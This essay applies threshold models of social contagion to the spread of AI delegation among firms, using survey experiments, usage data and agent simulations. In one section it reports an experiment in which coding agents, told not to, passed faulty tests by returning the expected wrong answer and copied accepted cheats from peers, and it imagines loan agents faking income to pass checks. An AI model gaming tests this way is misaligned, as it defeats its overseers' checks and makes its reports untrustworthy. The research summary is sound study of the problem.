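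The announcement replaced one agent with another, so the coding work remained delegated. Taking it back could be much harder than switching agents. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), people who delegate lose the skill they would need to resume the work, and colleagues' delegation adds to the pressure to delegate. Once skill is nearly gone in the model, it returns extremely slowly even if the AI is removed.

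### What firms believe about their rivals

Engineers in one company can see each other's work, but firms often have to guess what their competitors are doing. Two teams of economists, with several members in common, used central-bank surveys to measure those guesses and test whether correcting them changed firms' plans. They chose at random which firms to inform, so a shared cause such as a better AI model would affect informed and uninformed firms alike.

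Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, studied about 3,000 Italian firms in a Bank of Italy survey. Each firm estimated what share of companies of its size and sector used robots or AI. Half then learned the actual share, calculated from the previous year's survey. All the firms then estimated the share for 2027 and stated their own plans. Firms that weren't told the actual share underestimated current use by 24.6 percentage points on average, and 93% of them gave estimates that were clearly too low.

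Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders*, ran a similar experiment with 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries through a European Central Bank survey. They asked only about AI, with separate questions about similar firms at home and in Germany, France and Italy. The firms' estimates of AI investment at home averaged about 16%, 14 points too low. Random noise would not make most firms err in the same direction, but it may explain some of the gap. The actual shares were also survey estimates, based on an average of 56 firms each and sometimes as few as three.

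Cullen and colleagues suggest that beliefs about adoption go out of date because it grows so fast, and that some firms hide what they use in order to keep an advantage. People therefore underestimate how many others have already moved or are ready to, as they do in Kuran's 1989 account of hidden preferences.

In a threshold model, firms react to the adoption they perceive. In the industry of 100 firms with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.3, nearly all the firms eventually delegate. But if every firm notices only half of those that have delegated, adoption stops at about 2.7 firms. If someone publishes an accurate count, adoption resumes and nearly all the firms follow, although no firm's threshold has changed. A regulator monitoring adoption could therefore set off a cascade by publishing such a count to inform the public.

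### What the information changed

The information did change beliefs. Informed Italian firms expected 27% of their competitors to be using robots or AI by 2027, while uninformed firms expected 19%. In the EU survey, informed firms expected 28% of similar firms in their own country to invest in AI over the next twelve months, while uninformed firms expected 24%.

Plans changed less consistently. In Italy, 44% of informed firms intended to use robots by 2027, compared with 38% of uninformed firms, but plans for AI were almost the same in both groups. In the EU survey, informed firms expected to put 10.1% of their total investment into AI, and uninformed firms 8.3%.

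To measure how strongly firms react to one another, the researchers related the change in firms' plans to the change in beliefs that the information had caused. The table shows how many points a firm's plans rose for each extra point in the share of competitors it expected to adopt. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Survey | What the firm planned | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
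|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | To use robots by 2027 | 0.70 | 0.31 to 1.10 |
| Italy | To use predictive AI by 2027 | 0.02 | −0.46 to 0.50 |
| Italy | To use generative AI by 2027 | 0.07 | −0.39 to 0.52 |
| Twelve EU countries | To invest anything in AI within a year | 0.54 | −0.22 to 1.31 |
| Twelve EU countries | Share of total investment going to AI | 0.57 | 0.24 to 0.90 |

Yes-or-no decisions are the closest to Granovetter's model, and neither experiment found a reliable peer effect on such decisions about AI, though the intervals are wide enough to include a moderate one. Baumann and colleagues found a clear effect only on how much firms planned to spend.

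The Italian result for AI is also hard to interpret because firms learned the combined share of competitors using robots or AI, so a manufacturer could reasonably have taken a high figure as news about robots. Cullen and colleagues suggest that there was less room for an increase because about half the uninformed firms already planned to use AI by 2027. They also suggest that news of other firms' choices may have seemed less urgent because most firms that used AI were still experimenting with it.

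Baumann and colleagues also found that firms that had overestimated their competitors lowered their spending plans when they learned the true figure. A reminder that AI exists would not have lowered those plans. Firms might have lowered them to give the answer they thought the researchers expected, but Cullen and colleagues consider this unlikely in their own survey, since it should have affected plans for AI as much as plans for robots.

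In the EU experiment, beliefs about similar firms in Germany, France and Italy also had no significant effect on firms' plans. The effect of beliefs about firms at home was significantly different. If lenders behave the same way, the peers that count toward a lender's threshold are mostly domestic rivals, and delegation that spread through one country's lenders would not easily spread to another's.

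Neither experiment settles whether firms react because they fear losing customers or because they learn something about the technology. The difference matters because cascades based on learning are easier to reverse. In the EU survey, the effect was larger for small firms (0.84) than for large ones (0.43), and larger in less concentrated markets, which suggests that firms respond to competition. But the information changed beliefs too little among small firms and in less concentrated markets for those estimates to be reliable. In Italy, the effect on robots was, if anything, slightly larger in concentrated markets, which suggests learning. Cullen and colleagues mention a German experiment in which firms became more likely to adopt AI after receiving information about its productivity benefits and its use in their industry. That result doesn't settle the question either, because the firms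 received both kinds of information at once.

### From a measured slope to a cascade

The estimates look like Granovetter's reaction slope, the number of adopters that one extra adopter directly brings in. If 0.57 were such a slope, the multiplier would be 1/(1 − slope), so a regulator's order that made ten lenders delegate would lead to 23 delegating in total. The ends of the interval would give 13 and 97.

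But the 0.57 concerns how much firms invest in AI, not whether they adopt it. A firm that raises AI from 8% to 10% of its investment was already an adopter, and 78% of the uninformed firms expected to invest something. The corresponding figure for adoption is the 0.54 in the row above, whose interval is compatible both with firms that ignore one another and with an industry about to tip. The estimate for robots relates a firm's plans for robots to its beliefs about rivals' use of robots or AI, whereas a reaction slope has to compare the same choice for the firm and its rivals.

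Both surveys also recorded intentions. Of the uninformed Italian firms, 25% used generative AI in 2025 and 52% intended to by 2027. Cullen and colleagues note that firms may forget their plans, find the costs higher than expected or fail to get financing. They hope to use later surveys and tax and customs records to see what the firms did.

Another difficulty is that the estimates describe reactions to beliefs, which follow real adoption only loosely. Baumann and colleagues found almost no relationship between the average belief in a country and how many of its firms had invested in AI. If a firm's belief rose by half a point for every point of real adoption, each point of real adoption would raise spending plans by only 0.285 points, and the multiplier would fall from 2.3 to 1.4. Better information about competitors would make firms more responsive to each other.

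An estimate below 1 does not rule out tipping. F stays between 0 and 1, so its average slope between no adoption and full adoption never exceeds 1, even in an industry with a sharp tipping point. In the industry of 100 firms with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, the slope is 0.72 at the four firms where adoption settles and about 3.3 once 25 firms have delegated. Researchers who ran an experiment while adoption stood at four would find 0.72, and might wrongly conclude that the industry could not tip.

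The EU estimate is also local. It comes from firms that expected about a quarter of their competitors to invest, and it gives most weight to those whose first guesses were furthest off and who then revised them most. It also averages over twelve countries and many sectors, which could hide a few that are on a steep part of their curve. To find the steep parts, researchers could ask each firm what it would do if 10%, 30% or 50% of its rivals had adopted, as Lazzaro and colleagues did with their urns.

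### How much of this is delegation

The surveys of firms measure AI use and spending, much of which is for advice. In the EU survey, 70% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, but only 9% described their use as significant. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43% of American workers and 32% of workers in six European countries used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026. Those figures would include a worker who occasionally asks a chatbot to improve a sentence.

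Records of conversations with AI systems come closer to measuring delegation. Anthropic separates automation, in which the system does the task largely by itself, from augmentation, in which the person and the system work on it together. Anthropic (2026) studied a week of use in February 2026 and found that augmentation had risen slightly since November. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that it rose from 52% to 53% of conversations on the Claude.ai chat service. At most 47% of those conversations were therefore delegation in February, and the share had not grown since November.

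This may understate the change, because people increasingly delegate through other products. In its Economic Index report of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided by itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than conversations in its chat and office products. About two thirds of the gap came from people handing over more of the work on the same kinds of task. For a blog post or an article, for example, the typical chat conversation took 13 rounds, while the typical Claude Code session contained one request. The gap shrank but did not disappear when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same AI model.

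The choice of product seems to affect how much people delegate, although people may choose Claude Code because they already want to delegate. A product change can also be a shared cause of delegation. If a software supplier replaced the chat window in its lending system with an agent that completes the loan file, hundreds of lenders might begin delegating in the same month without having watched one another.

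Anthropic is an extreme case of heavy use. According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), by August 2026 the AI agents that employees worked with interactively were putting in six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Like the loan officer with four hundred files a day, they may lack the time to use their right to refuse. The software-engineering researcher Michaela Greiler told LeadDev that some engineers now approve AI-written code after only a cursory check. A survey would probably record these engineers as using AI and reviewing the results.

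### Orders and shared causes

Many people use AI because their employer wants them to. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed more than 30,000 American employees in a Gallup panel from 2023 to early 2026. The share using AI at least several times a week rose from under 10% to 27%. Employees who said their organization had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to be in this group than similar employees who did not say so. Bick and colleagues found that differences in occupation, industry, firm size and demographics statistically account for about 55% of the gap in AI use between American and European workers. With how often employers encourage AI use added, these factors account for nearly all of the gap.

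Neither result proves that encouragement causes use. An employee who uses AI every day is more likely to have noticed the company's strategy, and companies may encourage AI most where staff are already keen. But if encouragement works, it would make colleagues start at about the same time, and in a study without data on encouragement, that pattern would look like peer influence.

Makridis also found that most of the growth since 2024 came from occasional users becoming frequent ones, with few new users. A yes-or-no threshold model of AI use would miss most of that growth. Such a model may still fit the later decision to give AI a whole class of tasks, because a worker who has tried AI for months is then making a new choice, and colleagues' experience could matter again. None of these studies records when workers make that choice.

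Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, treats automation directed from the top and experimentation from below as separate ways of adapting to AI. Threshold models fit experimentation from below better. An order to use AI lowers the threshold of everyone it covers to zero, and an order to stop can end adoption whatever colleagues do, as when Microsoft decided to discontinue most engineers' Claude Code licences.

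Orders and peer influence are hard to separate in practice. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that a manager's own use may signal an instruction, and they had no direct measure of instructions. So the *LeadDev* headline, which credits peer pressure and rules out mandates, overstates their findings. The psychologist Cat Hicks told LeadDev that an engineer may join because colleagues' enthusiasm makes it feel safe to learn, or because she is afraid of looking foolish and angering her boss, and that early adoption figures look identical in both cases. A threshold combines both motives in one number, but the frightened engineer would probably be more likely to stop once the boss lost interest.

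An order inside a company can also be that company's response to its competitors. A bank's chief executive might tell every branch to automate loan approvals because five rival banks already have. The threshold is then the bank's, and its branches should not count as separate decisions. Suppose the bank has ten branches and installs the system in one more each month. An analyst who counted how many branches had switched before each one would record thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, as in the first group of ten lenders, though no branch had watched another. The difference would appear only if something interrupted the sequence. If head office cancelled the programme after the fifth branch, the other five would keep their loan officers. Among the ten lenders, the sixth would delegate anyway, because it had already seen five others do so.

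## 2025 to 2026: when AI agents are among those who decide

A bank could also let an AI agent choose its software suppliers or decide which back-office tasks to automate next. The agent would probably look at what other banks have done, as a manager would, so it would have its own threshold. Delegating the choice would change the mix of thresholds in the industry, even if no manager had changed their mind about AI.

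### Thresholds of people and of agents

Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024), in *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, showed how to estimate a person's threshold from a choice experiment. Participants repeatedly decide whether to accept something whose features vary, and one of the features is how many of their contacts have already accepted it. Let v be how much more attractive accepting is than declining when no contact has accepted, and let w be how much that attraction grows as the share of accepting contacts goes from none to all. The two options are equally attractive when the share equals

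threshold = −v/w.

Someone with a v of −1 and a w of 2 has a threshold of 50%. If w were only 0.5, the formula would give 200%, so this person would decline even if all their contacts had accepted. If v is positive, the person accepts whatever the others do. People who care little about their contacts' choices therefore either accept or decline regardless of them.

In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025) repeated two choice experiments, first run on people, with AI agents based on five language models. One experiment was about supporting a policy and the other about adopting an app. People's thresholds were concentrated near zero and near 100%, while the agents' were concentrated only near the low end.

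They then ran 155,520 simulations on 18 networks in which agents replaced some of the people. When 20% of the members were agents based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, the policy had 1.14 times as much support as it did among people alone, and the app had 2.22 times as many adopters. The two figures are hard to compare, because adoption can grow by a factor of 2.22 only if it would have been below 45% without agents.

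Each agent in these experiments had a persona, a short description of a person to imitate, and its choices had no consequences. An agent that buys software for a bank has different instructions and spends real money. The language models were also old or small by the standards of late 2026, and the networks in the simulations never changed, whereas such an agent could look up hundreds of other firms in a minute.

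By the formula above, an agent may have a low threshold because it likes the product, not because it readily imitates others. Language models tend to agree with whoever is asking, and an agreeable agent would accept many proposals before any of its contacts had. Such agents might speed up adoption in an industry even though they pay little attention to one another.

### When a quarter of the deciders are agents

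Granovetter's formula can show what a minority with low thresholds does to everyone else. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the thresholds of the people who decide for firms in a large industry have an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 points, as in an earlier example, while the agents' thresholds have an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 5. If agents make up a share a of the deciders, the threshold distribution of the whole industry is

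F(r) = (1 − a)·H(r) + a·A(r),

where H is the distribution for people and A the one for agents. Solving F(r) = r gives the following results.

| Agents' share of the deciders | Average threshold | Adoption settles at | Tipping point beyond which the rest follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.8% | 14.4% |
| 10% | 23.5% | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 22% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| 24% | 21.4% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| 25% | 21.25% | nearly 100% | none |

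Adoption stalls just under 2% when 20% of the deciders are agents, but spreads to nearly the whole industry when 25% are. The boundary is at about 24.1%. Nobody's threshold differs between the two cases, but at 25% the agents' early adoptions raise overall adoption enough to meet the thresholds of nearly all the people, who would not otherwise have adopted. Adoption then takes about 29 rounds to pass 5%, and almost everyone else follows in about six more.

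The result depends on the agents having different thresholds. If every agent had a threshold of exactly 10%, perhaps because all the firms had bought the same product with the same settings, no agent would adopt until a tenth of the industry had. Adoption would then stop at about half a percent, even with agents making up a quarter of the deciders. But the industry would be easier to tip from outside. A push to 10% would make all the agents adopt at once, which would be enough to lead the people to adopt too.

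It also depends on people counting an agent's choice like any other. If people in the industry paid attention only to what other people had chosen, adoption would stop at about 2% even with agents at 25%, because the agents are too few to trigger further adoption among themselves. But a manager at one bank may not know whether a person or an agent chose the supplier at another, so even someone who wanted to ignore the agents' choices might find it difficult.

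The share of agents among the deciders is unlikely to stay fixed. Each firm that lets an AI system decide what to automate next replaces a person with an agent, which makes the next such step more likely. An industry that had settled with agents at 20% could therefore cross the boundary even if the technology became no more appealing.

### What sets an agent's threshold

Researchers can question the same agent thousands of times, so they can measure its threshold much more precisely than a person's. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told an agent how many of its ten peers accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston and measured how likely it was to accept the claim too. The probability rose along an S-shaped curve, and they defined the threshold as the number of peers at which it reached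 50%.

The threshold depended heavily on the wording. It took three peers to convince agents of a plausible claim if the peers were described as experts, and 9.4 if they were described as unreliable. Agents whose instructions described them as credulous accepted even implausible claims from a single peer, and those described as hardened sceptics never accepted any claim. A supplier that sells agents to hundreds of banks could therefore change all the agents' thresholds with one edit to the instructions, which is more direct control than anyone has over human thresholds.

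Banerjee and Moghaddas then connected 30 agents in a network. Near the edge of the cascade window, the same claim spread to nearly everyone in some runs and to few in others. It also spread further in networks of close-knit groups (67% of agents on average) than in random networks with the same number of links (43%), as expected if agents need to hear a claim from several peers. Once all the agents had accepted a claim, they kept believing it after the researchers removed the committed believers who had started its spread. Both language models were small, and the agents faced no consequences for their beliefs about the weather.

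In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) examined Watts's assumption that members of a network respond to the fraction of their contacts who have adopted. They asked an agent whether it would share a political post, and varied how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared the post. An agent that followed 20 accounts became more likely than not to share the post once 28% to 34% of them had, depending on the post. For an agent that followed 152 accounts, 8% to 12% was enough. The number of accounts required still rose, from about six to between 12 and 18, so the threshold was neither a fixed fraction nor a fixed number.

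Extra contacts would therefore protect these agents less than they protect the members of Watts's networks. One contact who shares would still rarely be enough to tip the best-connected agents, but a seed of a few per cent could reach them more easily than Watts's rule implies.

Baumann and Starnini also used their measurements to predict cascades. An agent that declines a post may get another chance when one more contact shares it. If f(m) is the chance that it shares when m contacts have, and it gets a new chance each time, the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

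1 − (1 − f(1))·(1 − f(2))· … ·(1 − f(m)).

If an agent has a 10% chance of sharing each time a contact shares, for example, there is a 41% chance that it has shared after five contacts have. In a cascade, the agent behaves exactly as if it had drawn a fixed, hidden threshold at the start. A threshold model therefore fits even an agent that decides by chance each time, as long as it cannot take back what it has shared.

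They put these probabilities into Gleeson and Cahalane's equations and compared the predictions with simulations of 1,000 agents. On the two networks with sharp tipping points, a cascade needed a seed of 6% to 21% of the agents, depending on the post and the network, and the predictions were close. When they ignored the number of contacts and used one average response for all agents, they wrongly predicted that a tiny seed would tip the most uneven network, which needed a seed of 6% to 15%.

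This is a much better forecast than anyone has made for people, but it took about two million queries per post and covered only one small language model with one set of instructions, which told the agent to maximize engagement. The agents also had no memory, so the only thing from earlier in the cascade that could affect them was the number of contacts who had shared the post.

### Majorities that agents cannot leave

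In the experiments so far, agents mostly added themselves to a growing group. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, let agents switch between two opinions in either direction. They tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions. One agent at a time learned what all the others currently supported and chose again. If m is the share supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, the agent chose the first with a probability close to

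½ · (tanh[β(m + h)] + 1).

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The number h is the agents' own bias towards the first opinion, and β measures how strongly they follow the majority. In Granovetter's terms, β is the reaction slope when an unbiased group is evenly divided, so an unbiased group can get stuck on either side only if β is above 1.

If β is 2 and the bias h is 0.2, each agent in an evenly divided group would choose the first opinion 69% of the time, and the whole group would soon move towards it. But if the group begins almost unanimous for the second opinion, about 94% of the agents go on supporting it, even though each is biased towards the first. At this β, the bias would have to exceed about 0.27 for the group to switch.

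Groups of agents based on Gemma 3, a Google model, could become trapped in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. For one such pair, De Marzo and colleagues changed the majority in a group of 50 by adding 35 stubborn agents, and the new majority persisted after they removed those agents. For another pair, with a stronger bias, the group returned to its old opinion even after 225 stubborn agents had tried to change it.

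If agents chose suppliers in this way, a supplier could win a market by paying for a temporary majority, much as Granovetter and Soong described with price cuts. The agents might keep buying from that supplier even if each of them preferred a competitor's product when tested alone.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can copy behavior from one another that their owners do not want. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents had instructions not to get round the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Cheating meant writing code that passed the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

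Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In most of the other experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Vaid varied how many accepted cheats the record contained. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the share of agents that would have cheated if each visible cheat had an independent chance of leading an agent to cheat, as in the spread of a disease.

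| Model (all from OpenAI) | Cheated after seeing no accepted cheat | After one | After three | Expected after three if each had a separate chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

About half of the Luna agents and three quarters of the GPT-4.1 agents had a threshold of one accepted cheat, which made them vulnerable in Watts's sense. Terra fits the disease model badly, because two further cheats persuaded far fewer agents than they would have if each had a separate chance of persuading an agent. Its agents look more like a mixture of some that one example can tip and others that would resist three. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. Vaid mentions another team's finding that an earlier Claude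 model copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these differences may not carry over to other tasks.

The table cannot show that agents count how many others have cheated, because a threshold of one gives the same result as copying the first working example. A cheat does teach a method, but some of the other experiments suggest that agents also took an accepted cheat as permission. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, though the code was the same. Permission can't be the whole explanation, because 59 of 172 agents still cheated when an AI reviewer had assigned the label and rejected all but one of the cheats.

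The clearest parallel to Watts's model is an experiment with 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code, and left out the labels. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents said nothing, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they warned that the test was faulty, it reached only 12%.

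Cheating spread somewhat further in random networks (34%) than in ones where neighbours shared neighbours (26%). It should spread further in random networks if one neighbour is enough to sway an agent, and less far if agents need several, as Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents did. But Vaid's experiment had little power to detect a difference. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second of the two problems Vaid gave the networks, so the task mattered at least as much as the neighbours.

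The 44% and 2% also come from comparing agents whose neighbours happened to differ, as the Microsoft figures came from comparing engineers. The evidence that one agent's cheating causes another's comes mainly from the smaller experiments, in which Vaid decided what each agent saw.

A bank whose loan agents can read one another's approved files would have a similar shared record. If one agent got a weak application through the automatic checks by entering the applicant's hoped-for income as actual income, others could learn the trick from the file. A bank that had tested each agent separately before delegating the work would have found little wrong. Vaid suggests that warnings need to arrive before a system accepts the first cheat. A warning in the team chat cut cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the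 same warning.

### A few firms that go first

The early adopters could be agents with low thresholds or a few unusual firms. Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (2026), in *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, simulated 1,000 firms that could adopt a digital technology. They present the simulation as an explanation of how a cascade could happen, not as a forecast for any industry.

Each firm watched four others on average. In most of the simulations, a firm considered only those worth more than itself, and adopted once a large enough share of them had the technology. This threshold averaged 70%. Almirall and colleagues counted a cascade when at least half the firms adopted and most of the growth came in a rapid burst.

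When all firms had the same threshold, a cascade occurred in 20% of runs. When 5% of firms had very low thresholds, and the others' were raised slightly to keep the average at 70%, it occurred in 86%. As in Granovetter's crowd, the outcome depended on how thresholds were distributed, not only on their average. In a separate comparison, cascades occurred in 51% of runs when the low-threshold firms were scattered at random and in every run when they were the best-connected firms. An AI agent that chose software for hundreds of firms would be similarly well connected.

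Cascades never occurred under a plain bandwagon rule, in which firms looked at all their contacts, and adoption typically rose only from 1% of firms to 1.2%. This is weaker evidence against Granovetter's and Watts's models than it seems, because a typical firm with four contacts and a threshold of 70% needs three of them to adopt first. A firm that looks only at more successful contacts may have just one, and if that one has the technology, the share is 100%. Ignoring less successful contacts can thus make a hard-to-tip firm vulnerable. Cascades disappeared when Almirall and colleagues required at least two successful adopters among a firm's four contacts.

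When firms had more contacts, cascades no longer depended on a single example. Firms that watched 20 others typically saw about nine successful adopters before adopting. Cascades disappeared again once firms watched 100 or more.

Lowering everyone's threshold a little can tip an industry more reliably than creating a few firms with low thresholds. Almirall and colleagues compared the two methods using the same total change in thresholds. When the change was small, creating a low-threshold minority led to a cascade in 40% of runs, and lowering everyone's threshold did so in 37%. When it was larger, the minority led to a cascade in 74% of runs and the general reduction in 100%. In the invented industry with agents, the two methods require almost the same average reduction. Adoption sweeps the industry once agents have lowered the average threshold by about 3.6 points, and it would also do so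 if every person's threshold fell by about that much.

Almirall and colleagues chose settings close to the edge of the region where cascades occur, so that differences would show. They also assumed that firms with the technology earned average returns ten times as high as other firms, 150% per period against 15%. When they reduced the advantage to one and a half times, no cascades occurred, although a rise in returns from 15% to 22.5% would be a large gain for, say, a lender that automated its loan approvals.
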